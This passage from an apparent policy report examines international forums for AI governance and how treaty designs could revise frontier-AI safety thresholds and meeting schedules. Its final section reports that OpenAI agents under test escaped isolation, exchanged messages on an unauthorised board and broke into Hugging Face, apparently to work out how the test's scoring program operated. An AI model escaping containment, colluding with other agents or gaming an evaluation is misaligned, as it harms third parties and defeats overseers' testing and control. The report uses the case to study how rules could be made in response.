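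Other members only partly filled the gap. China promised an extra $500 million between 2025 and 2030, or roughly $100 million a year. Germany and Britain were also cutting spending on global health, so the American exit explains only part of the shortage. In May 2026 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, expected to fund 90% of the reduced base budget and warned that the rest would be hard to raise.

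Rule-making continued. The amended health regulations took effect on schedule, and in May 2025 the Assembly adopted a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, after the United States stopped negotiating. EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reports that members passed more than 20 decisions and 13 resolutions without the United States at the 2026 Assembly.

The Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature until members finish an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. They missed their target of May 2026 and are now aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* describes a dispute between richer countries, which want anonymous access to genetic data,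 and poorer ones, which fear they will then have no claim on the resulting vaccines. The American exit is not the obvious cause of the delay, but it may make the bargain less attractive to poorer countries, since many large drug companies are American.

Argentina's attempt to follow raised a legal problem because the country had never reserved a right to leave. It relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows withdrawal from a treaty without an exit clause only in limited circumstances. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* (2026) reports that Tedros advised that the notice "should not be accepted as effective", but the WHO's executive board recommended accepting it. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Assembly declined to recognise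 the withdrawal formally and left Argentina's status open. The Assembly could not make Argentina take part, but it avoided confirming that any member may leave at will.

### Which remedies have moved a state that can retaliate?

Pressure works differently on a state that can retaliate. In 2012 the European Union began charging foreign airlines for the emissions of their flights to and from European airports. Like port inspection, the scheme applied to every carrier that landed, whether or not its government agreed. China barred its airlines from taking part, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to forbid American airlines from complying. That November, the EU suspended the charge for flights between Europe and other continents.

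The European threat put pressure on ICAO to act, and in 2016 it agreed on a global scheme. The large states that had rejected the EU's rule could accept this scheme, but it mainly requires airlines to buy offsets for growth in emissions, which is much less than the EU had wanted.

Ship inspection has provoked less resistance, probably because most governments already accept the main safety rules and the inspectors do not collect a tax. Japan gave up its objection to the whaling moratorium under pressure from the United States, which was at least as powerful as Japan, but it eventually left the International Whaling Commission. A forum of middle-sized states could not count on most governments already accepting its rules, or on being as powerful as the state it was pressing.

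Offers have worked better than penalties with large states. China had stated its terms and joined once the other parties met them. Russia's ratification of Kyoto also followed a deal, though that deal required little of Russia. In both cases the government wanted something that the others could withhold until it ratified. The WHO had nothing comparable to offer the United States, whose government regarded membership itself as the burden.

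## The AI forums that exist and what each can revise

Governments have set up several forums on AI since 2023, but so far these have produced little that major states would need to opt out of. Most issue statements that later meetings don't have to revisit. The table applies the four questions from the first section to the main forums and texts.

| Forum or text | What it maintains | What triggers a revision | Whose consent a change needs | What happens if a state refuses |
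| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI summits | A new declaration each time, plus company commitments made in Seoul | A government offers to host another summit | Each government or company that signs | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | No negotiated text; the co-chairs write a summary | A yearly meeting, next due in May 2027 | Nobody's, for the summary | It can stay away, as the United States did |
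| World AI Cooperation Organization | A founding agreement | Not reported | Not reported | Non-members are not bound |
| Council of Europe convention | A treaty on AI and human rights | A proposal from a party, the parties' conference or the Committee of Ministers | The Committee of Ministers, then every party | The amendment fails |
| G7 code of conduct | Eleven actions for AI developers | "As necessary", with no date | All seven governments, by custom | The G7 issues no joint text |
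| Paris appeal | One declaration | Nothing scheduled | Each signatory | Nothing |

Two other efforts have no agreed text yet. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, and Britain wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

### A summit series that depends on its hosts

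Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 governments, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on the risks of frontier AI. South Korea and Britain held the second in Seoul in May 2024, France and India held the third in Paris in February 2025, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth is scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027 in Geneva, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office.

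The series has no founding document or secretariat. Each host chooses the theme and usually the name. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, Paris the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Geneva's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the programme.

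The Hague Peace Conferences also depended on a government choosing to call the next one. A government has always agreed to host the next AI summit, but the gaps between summits have grown from about six months to nine, then twelve, then sixteen, which is long enough for a developer to release several generations of a system. The larger problem has been continuity, because a new host has no duty to finish what the last one started.

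The *International AI Safety Report* began at Bletchley and has continued as the summits changed hosts. The Logic reported that nearly 30 governments agreed at Bletchley to set up a scientific network to follow advances in AI. They also commissioned the report, which covers the evidence about AI risks and is chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The report summarises research and recommends no rules, so governments can support it without accepting any limits.

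### The Seoul promise on risk thresholds

The Seoul summit is the clearest test of whether the series can develop a norm, because governments there promised specific work. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds at which the risks from a frontier AI system would be severe without safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the United States, Britain, India, Japan and Saudi Arabia among the signatories, but not China. Their statement mentioned systems that could evade human oversight, or help non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France.

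A risk threshold is the level above which a risk is unacceptable. Suppose governments agree that an AI system must not add more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Nobody can measure that chance directly, so testers need a substitute, such as whether the system can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus. Governments therefore have to agree on both an acceptable level of risk and a test for whether a system exceeds it. If testing methods improve, governments may need to change the test without renegotiating the acceptable level of risk.

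| Summit | Who signed the main text | What it did about thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (the ministers' statement) | Promised to agree them |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Set none |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Dozens of countries, including the United States and China | Set none |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Not yet held | Not yet held |

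The deadline for thresholds passed at the Paris summit. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) describes the summit's declaration as a call for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The declaration, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covers only civil uses of AI. It praises the earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but proposes neither thresholds nor a new date for them. Britain, which had done most to start the work, did not sign. Its government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not do enough on national security.

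The United States returned a year later to sign the New Delhi declaration, which China also signed. The declaration concentrated on access to AI and its benefits for development. It had broader support than the agreement in Seoul, but its promises were less specific, so governments had less to object to.

Thresholds may have been premature. At Bletchley, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, acknowledged that there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise. Governments will struggle to agree on how much of a danger to allow if they cannot agree on how to measure it. Some of the Seoul signatories worked on measurement. Ten countries and the EU had signed a separate statement in Seoul on cooperation between public research institutes, which led to a network of national AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI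 Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Scientific uncertainty explains only part of the failure, since several companies set their own thresholds in the same period using much the same evidence. The Seoul ministers had also named no group to draft the thresholds, and France had no obligation to put the subject on its agenda. The American government changed three weeks before the Paris summit, and Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech there against excessive regulation of AI. A standing forum could not have made the United States agree, but it could have kept the item on its agenda until members completed it or decided to drop it.

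### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. Four more joined later. The signatories promised to assess risks throughout the life of a system, set thresholds for intolerable risks, and explain how they would stay below them. If a company could not reduce the risks enough, it would not develop or deploy the system. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit.

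The companies' promise specified who would write each document and by when, and it was kept more fully than the governments' promise. By spring 2025, about a dozen of the twenty companies had published a framework. Most of the rest had missed the deadline, for which the commitments set no penalty.

Each company sets its own thresholds, so the frameworks are not a shared norm. A company can also rewrite its framework without asking the other signatories or any government. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. This is the same conditional willingness as in the five-state example, with companies instead of states. A forum that reviewed the frameworks together could at least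 compare the thresholds and question a company that loosened its own.

No summit since Seoul has revised the commitments made there. In New Delhi, several companies announced additional commitments on sharing data about how people use AI and on testing systems in more languages.

California has gone further than any of the summits. A state law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law still lets the company choose the thresholds, so it makes revisions visible but does not control whether they tighten or loosen the framework. It is also some evidence that a voluntary text can be a step towards legislation, since legislators could build on documents that companies had already learned to write.

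### The UN Global Dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Both originated in the Global Digital Compact, a political commitment that UN members adopted in 2024. The Dialogue meets every year and covers only non-military uses. The panel has 40 members who serve as individuals, and its yearly reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

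The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue has a lasting mandate and a regular timetable, which are two parts of the definition of a standing forum, but it has no shared text that states can change.

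The meeting's main output was a summary by its two co-chairs, the permanent representatives of El Salvador and Estonia. El Salvador's representative, Egriselda López, also chairs the UN's new forum on cyber security. States did not negotiate or approve the summary, so none of them could block it, and nobody can hold a government to what the co-chairs wrote.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs identified: the promise of AI for development, unequal access to computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of them limits what a frontier developer may do, partly because many of the participating governments will never build a frontier system and have more immediate worries about AI than losing control of one.

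Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, credit the organisers with hearing from countries that other AI forums neglect. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Aneja and Gupta mainly criticise the Dialogue for having no legal authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They want it to separate questions that still need debate from well-documented harms, and to set firm expectations on those harms, including mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines.

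This would require a new mandate, which the General Assembly could grant by majority vote. But a majority could not make the United States attend. Aneja and Gupta acknowledge that its absence matters because US policies often shape those of other governments. The General Assembly's 2018 vote on cyber norms had the same limitation.

The panel presented a preliminary report at the start of the Dialogue, warning that AI capabilities are outpacing people's ability to manage the risks and that rules increasingly differ between regions. The ozone forum uses its scientific assessments to decide whether to change particular limits and dates. The UN panel reports more often than the ozone experts do, but the meeting that receives its reports has no limits to adjust.

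The 2025 resolution leaves governments one way to negotiate a text. It asks the Dialogue's co-chairs to seek common understandings among governments on priorities for AI governance. These would inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Governments could agree there on a list of subjects for later rules, though such a list would still fall short of a safety norm.

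### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, ten days after the UN Dialogue opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it a year earlier (Gokce, 2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

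WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, does not report how members will vote, how they can amend the agreement, or whether WAICO may adopt technical standards. Those rules would determine what it can do about frontier AI. ICAO, for example, can set aviation standards only because its founding treaty gives it that power. Without such a power, an organisation can hold meetings and publish advice, but its members would need a separate agreement to bind themselves.

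If the WAICO agreement contains no amendment rule, the Vienna Convention's defaults apply, and an amendment would bind only the members that accept it. That may be less of a problem at first than it was for shipping, because China is the only founder named by Xinhua that has companies among the leading frontier developers. A rule that China accepted would therefore cover most of the frontier work done in member countries, though it would not apply to the American companies.

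### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but China has not signed.

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory had done so by mid-2025; the Council of Europe's Treaty Office keeps the current count. The conference of the parties, the treaty's own forum, can begin work only once the convention is in force.

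Under article 23, the conference will consult periodically on how parties apply the convention. It can consider additions or amendments to the text and recommend how to interpret it. The article sets no interval between meetings. The secretary general calls a meeting when necessary, or when requested by a majority of the parties or by the Committee of Ministers, where the Council of Europe's members make decisions.

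Under Article 28, any party, the conference or the Committee of Ministers may propose an amendment. The conference gives its opinion on proposals it did not make, and the committee decides whether to approve the text. An approved amendment takes effect 30 days after every party has told the secretary general that it accepts it.

If the convention had 20 parties and 19 accepted an amendment but one never replied, the amendment would not take effect for anyone. Under SOLAS, that silence would count as consent. The convention's procedure is even stricter than the two-thirds rule in the 1960 version of SOLAS, under which no amendment took effect. One advantage over the Vienna Convention's default is that all parties always have the same text.

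A party from outside Europe, such as Japan, would have no vote when the Committee of Ministers approved an amendment, but could then block it by withholding its acceptance. The conference will probably rely instead on recommendations, which need no ratification.

The convention's scope also limits its use for frontier AI. It exempts activities that protect national security and excludes matters of national defence. It also generally leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Some of the most serious frontier risks arise at that stage, when a company is training a powerful system or using it internally. To cover those risks, the parties would have to read the testing exception broadly or amend the article with every party's consent.

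### A living document at the G7

The G7 leaders endorsed an *International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in October 2023. It came out of the Hiroshima process, which Japan began during its G7 presidency that year. The code lists eleven actions for companies, such as testing systems for risks before release, protecting them from theft and publicly reporting their limitations. The G7 called the code a living document that governments would update as necessary, but set no date for updates and gave no body the task of making them.

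The main development since then has been a reporting framework, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched in February 2025. It is a questionnaire on how companies apply the code, and about twenty organisations answered in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers without grading them. The framework did not change the wording of the code's eleven actions. The Paris declaration of November 2026 cites the Hiroshima process as groundwork but mentions no new version of the code.

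A single member can stop the G7 from agreeing a new text, as the United States did in autumn 2026. France, which held the presidency, wanted a high-level group to test advanced systems and share information about risks and incidents. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a report by Politico Europe, says the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held two ministerial meetings to seek support. The United States would not join a statement with the other six members and asked to wait for its own assessment. A White House official called the proposal vague and said the administration was worried about needless bureaucracy.

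France published a summary in its own name after the October meeting, much as the UN co-chairs had done in July. It mentions closer coordination on incidents and a possible high-level group, but the other members did not have to accept the summary. France intended to resume the talks in December.

### The Paris appeal of 9 November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron also tried an approach in which a government that refused to sign could no longer hold up the others. On 9 November he brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and some of them signed a declaration on AI safety and security. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. China, Google and Meta did not sign either (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

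Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also names Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one of the companies, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are on both lists.

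The declaration remained open to new endorsements, so the three extra states may have joined late. But ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) names the same three among the countries whose leaders attended, so the Dutch government may have listed participants as signatories. Even on the longer list, only five of the 27 countries that made the Seoul promise signed in Paris.

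The wording differs too. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. Canada posted its copy about an hour before France did, so it may have used an earlier draft. A treaty has a depositary that keeps the authentic text and the list of parties, so governments can check both.

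The declaration's commitments fall on different groups:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier systems and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository.
- Developers will disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their systems. They will install ways to shut a system down, including during training and internal use.
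- Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, and they recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale harm.
- All of them will share information on serious incidents and explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

Two of these go beyond what the Council of Europe's convention clearly covers, since they address systems a company has not released. The declaration is more explicit than the Seoul company commitments about shutting down systems in training, but it does not repeat the promise to stop developing a system whose risks a company cannot reduce. It cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork and does not replace them, so a company that signed both has still made that promise.

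Several commitments have qualifications that weaken them. Developers commit to supporting independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with their existing arrangements. The commitment to comply strictly with safety standards covers only those that national authorities establish or recognise, so a developer in a country without any has nothing specific to follow.

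The declaration contains no timetable, sanctions or date for another meeting. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how effective they can be without the United States and China. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc also points out that it sets no shared risk limits. Thirty months after Seoul, the signatories had returned to the earlier problem of how to test a system and compare the results. They promised a structured framework for doing so, but did not say who would draft it or by when.

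## How a recurring frontier AI forum could revise safety norms

Researchers have gone into more detail than the signatories of the Paris appeal about how states could maintain rules on frontier AI. Since 2023 they have published several designs for international agreements on advanced AI, some with detailed rules for amending the text. No government has adopted any of these designs, but older forums show how similar rules have worked.

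### The published designs

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group. It aims to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until it is safe. It would mainly do this by limiting the computing used to train a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

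An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body under a director-general would carry it out. The rules could change in three ways:

- **Emergency change.** If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can change the training limits at once. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and any Council member can veto it.
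- **Technical change.** The technical body can change definitions and methods, subject to a veto by any Council member.
- **Amendment.** The Council changes the articles by consensus. It must send every party the proposal with its reasons and expected effects, but the other parties have no vote.

All parties would also attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues compare this with the five-year review cycle for nuclear and biological weapons treaties, and say that AI changes so fast that even three years may be too long. They would require consensus for amendments so that parties cannot easily relax the limits under short-term pressure. They also want to stop overzealous officials from imposing restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit.

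Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar limit on training and asks how states should relax or end it. None of the treaties Finke surveys, which cover weapons, warships, climate and ozone, sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends that an AI agreement end after five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

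A party could leave Finke's agreement on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke bases this period on the fastest that a frontier data centre has been built, so that the signatories could respond if an outsider began building one. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and a departing state would also have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

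The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, has a looser plan. Its *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends that international standards organisations regularly review and update AI safety standards, though the recommendation doesn't specify how often. It also recommends that major economies recognise each other's test results. It points out that governments take years to negotiate rules, while AI changes by the month or even the week.

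Other researchers prefer a framework convention, which starts with general duties and leaves specific ones to later protocols. The ozone treaties developed this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 limited no chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, proposes a similar convention for AI. According to CIGI, the Canadian institute that published the paper, the convention would help states share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks and make legitimate choices about its future. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), counts nine potential protocols in the proposal. It also discusses listing the protocols and their timelines at the outset, which would make it harder for states to sign the general text without joining the protocols.

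*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) favours a hybrid with a wide scope and, from the start, some specific duties on issues where states already converge. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recommends a single framework with annexes for the UN Dialogue. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is already a framework convention. GPPi (2026), a research institute in Berlin, expects the treaty's effectiveness to depend partly on how its conference of the parties follows up.

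| Design | Who decides on changes | Scheduled review | Fast route | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, by consensus | Every three years | The director-general, for thirty days | Unlimited |
| Finke | The parties, on a new organisation's proposal | Within five years | None in the recommendation | Five years, extendable by two |
| World Internet Conference | Standards organisations | Regular, with no interval set | Emergency protocols between governments | No fixed term |
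| Framework convention | The states that accept each protocol | As the convention provides | Only if a protocol creates one | Usually unlimited |

A framework convention is the easiest of these to join, because a state can sign before accepting any limits. It is also the slowest to take effect, since each protocol needs its own negotiation and usually its own ratifications.

### Fixed duties and changing numbers

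A forum can fix a duty in the main text and put the numbers in an annex, as many of the treaties described earlier do. With AI, those numbers may have to change a great deal even if nobody's view of the danger changes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after one year what took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, after three years what took 2.7 × 10²⁵, and after five years what took about 2.4 × 10²⁶.

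To keep the permitted capability constant, the forum would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous level every year, or to one twenty-seventh by the first three-yearly conference. The draft agreement's ban on research into better algorithms would allow smaller cuts if states could enforce it. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving, equal to nearly two years of average progress at once.

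Other rules use a similar number for a different purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for extra scrutiny, which governments intended to raise over time so that it would cover only a few frontier systems. A threshold meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to spare smaller developers has to rise as they use more computing. A forum should therefore write the purpose next to the number, or members could present either change as a routine technical update. The whaling commission had this kind of trouble when its members used the same schedule of catch limits for opposite ends.

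An annex should also allow the forum to replace the measure itself. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Computation is easy to count but only a rough proxy for risk. If a small system became dangerous through better data or more computation during use, a threshold low enough to cover it might also restrict many harmless systems.

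### The interval between meetings

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a system can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double 3 times in a one-year cycle, 9 times in a three-year cycle and 15 times in a five-year cycle.

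Suppose that when the forum meets, the best system can complete a task that takes a person eight hours. If the trend continued, the best system could complete a 64-hour task a year later, and a task of about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work, after three years. After five years, the task would take a person about 130 years of full-time work. A projection that extreme is a good reason not to trust the trend that far ahead.

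The rate is uncertain over shorter periods too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but 196 days since 2019. The table shows how many doublings would fall between meetings at each rate.

| Meeting interval | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 196 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 4.1 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Three years | 12.3 | 9 | 5.6 |
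| Five years | 20.5 | 15 | 9.3 |

METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the values for recent systems by up to 20%. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best systems have reached that level, so nobody can be sure the trend is continuing. Task length also doesn't measure danger. A limit on training might slow the trend, although Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving AI even then. Still, even at the slowest rate in the table, systems would handle tasks nearly fifty times as long by the end of a three-year cycle.

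The meeting interval is only part of the delay. Suppose a danger appears the day after a yearly meeting, and the forum's rules take effect 18 months after adoption, the shortest ordinary timetable under SOLAS, the ship safety convention. Members would adopt a rule a year after the danger appeared and be bound by it after 30 months, or 7.5 doublings at the four-month rate. Meeting twice a year would save at most six months. Making rules bind six months after adoption, as adjustments under the Montreal Protocol normally do, would save 12 months.

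Some researchers want revisions more often than governments are likely to meet. Scholefield and colleagues report one proposal for states to review a computing threshold in Geneva at least once a year. They also cite a paper that argues for revising such thresholds as often as "every couple of months". In European and American rules, legislators and governments have left revisions to an agency or a minister. An international forum could similarly meet yearly and let a technical body adjust the thresholds between meetings, within a range set by members.

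A forum also has to meet on schedule. In 2024, Belfield expected AI summits to take place every six to twelve months and coordinate the testing of frontier systems. The gap before the next summit is sixteen months, and no summit has taken on that coordination.

### Early sessions and the evidence for them

A yearly forum needs a way to meet sooner in an emergency. It could hold a session whenever incidents pass a set number, but incident counts vary widely between databases. The World Internet Conference uses data from the OECD's incident monitor, which recorded about 400 incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. Finke cites a different database that counted 370 incidents in 2025. The OECD count for 2024 would have passed a threshold of 1,000 incidents a year, but the 2025 count Finke cites would not have.

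Finke also warns that someone who wanted to keep an agreement in force could deliberately cause incidents. It is at least as likely that a company that feared new rules would hide one. A forum could name a kind of event, such as an AI system breaking into another organisation's computers, and let a small group of members call a session when one occurs, so that it would not need to count incidents. The session would only have to consider the evidence, so a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary meeting.

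The *International AI Safety Report* is one candidate for assessing the evidence. Its full editions came out thirteen months apart, which would suit a yearly forum. But it only summarises published research, and a forum would need answers to narrower questions, such as whether a particular limit still excludes the systems members intended it to exclude. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels answer questions of this kind about ozone. The UN's scientific panel is another candidate, and the World Internet Conference wants it to help identify and classify frontier risks and give early warning.

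Neither group has the access that Scher and colleagues would give their technical body. That body could test systems trained within the limits to see whether the limits needed changing. Such tests would produce better evidence than published papers, but developers and governments would have to trust the testers with valuable secrets.

People can dispute what even a good test shows. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the view that a system that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do it is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a system might answer biology questions well but be of little help to someone trying to make a weapon. A forum could therefore call for further tests after such a result before tightening a rule.

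Experts should probably not make the final decision. Finke considers requiring states to get a council's approval before relaxing the limits, but expects states to resist this because they may weigh risks differently. One government might worry most about mass unemployment and another about losing control of AI. Experts could report how much the risks had changed, and governments could then decide how much risk to accept.

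A forum would need companies to take part because they have much of the evidence, but they also have a large financial interest in the result. Finke expects them to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for relaxing a limit, whatever its purpose. A sensible arrangement would require developers to submit test results and incident reports, and let them comment on drafts but not vote. Finke also encourages companies to adapt their own release rules into conditions that an international agreement could use. This could save time if someone else checked whether the conditions were strict enough.

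### What happens if members cannot agree

The designs by Scher and colleagues and by Finke both rely on agreement among the main states, but a deadlock would have opposite results. The limits in Scher and colleagues' superintelligence draft have no end date, so either the United States or China could keep them by refusing to relax them. Finke's agreement ends after five years unless the parties extend it, so a party could end it by refusing an extension. As a variation, Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories decide.

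The stricter side's advantage in the superintelligence draft shrinks as algorithms improve, because a fixed limit then restricts less. A Council member that wanted looser rules could veto every reduction and wait. The drafters could prevent this with a schedule that cut the limit to a third of its previous level each year unless the Council agreed to leave it unchanged. The 1987 controls on CFCs also tightened on dates set in advance. Any algorithmic progress would make a fixed limit wrong, whereas a schedule would be wrong only if progress were faster or slower than expected.

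A fixed term has the clear benefit of forcing a decision, as the 1995 deadline did for the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. But Finke also points out that developers who expected the agreement to end could prepare to expand quickly afterwards, and that everyone who wanted it to end would know when to lobby. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arms, shows how fragile renewal can be. The two governments extended it by five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

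The effect of a lapse clause depends on what replaces the norm. If nothing does, states that want no rule can wait for the deadline, but if a stricter limit takes over, they have to negotiate. Reverting to the previous rule is best suited to temporary emergency measures, because it limits the damage an official can do by acting on thin evidence. Under the superintelligence draft, for example, if the director-general cut the limit on 1 March and the Council did not approve the cut, the old limit would return at the end of the month.

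A forum could refuse opt-outs from a duty, such as keeping dangerous systems secure, but still let a state use different methods if it reported them, as ICAO members do with aviation standards. Other members could then ask whether those methods worked as well as the agreed ones.

### A worked case: agents that escaped a test

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

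METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test's scoring program operated, more than at stealing the answers.

If a standing forum on frontier AI had existed and had called an early session, its members might have agreed on a norm that developers must keep agents under test from reaching outside computers. An annex could have covered the details, such as how to cut off network access, whether agents may communicate with each other, and how soon a developer must warn the victim of a breach.

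If the forum had adopted the norm in October 2026 on the shortest ordinary SOLAS timetable, the period for objections would have run until October 2027 and the norm would have become binding about April 2028. At the four-month doubling rate, AI systems would by then handle tasks more than twenty times as long as at adoption. But SOLAS requires members to have a proposal for six months before the committee considers it, so a text circulated on 21 July 2026 could not have come up for adoption before late January 2027. It would then have become binding in about late July 2028, two years after the attack.

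A political commitment could have applied on the day of adoption, but it would have bound no one. A two-track procedure would have used both forms:

| Date | Political commitment | Binding norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 | Members and developers that endorse it start to apply it | The forum adopts the text and the objection period begins |
| Early 2027 | Developers report how they isolate agents and what has gone wrong | No change |
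| October 2027 | The yearly meeting reviews the reports and adjusts the annex | The objection period ends |
| April 2028 | The binding norm replaces it for states that have not objected | The norm and the adjusted annex take effect |

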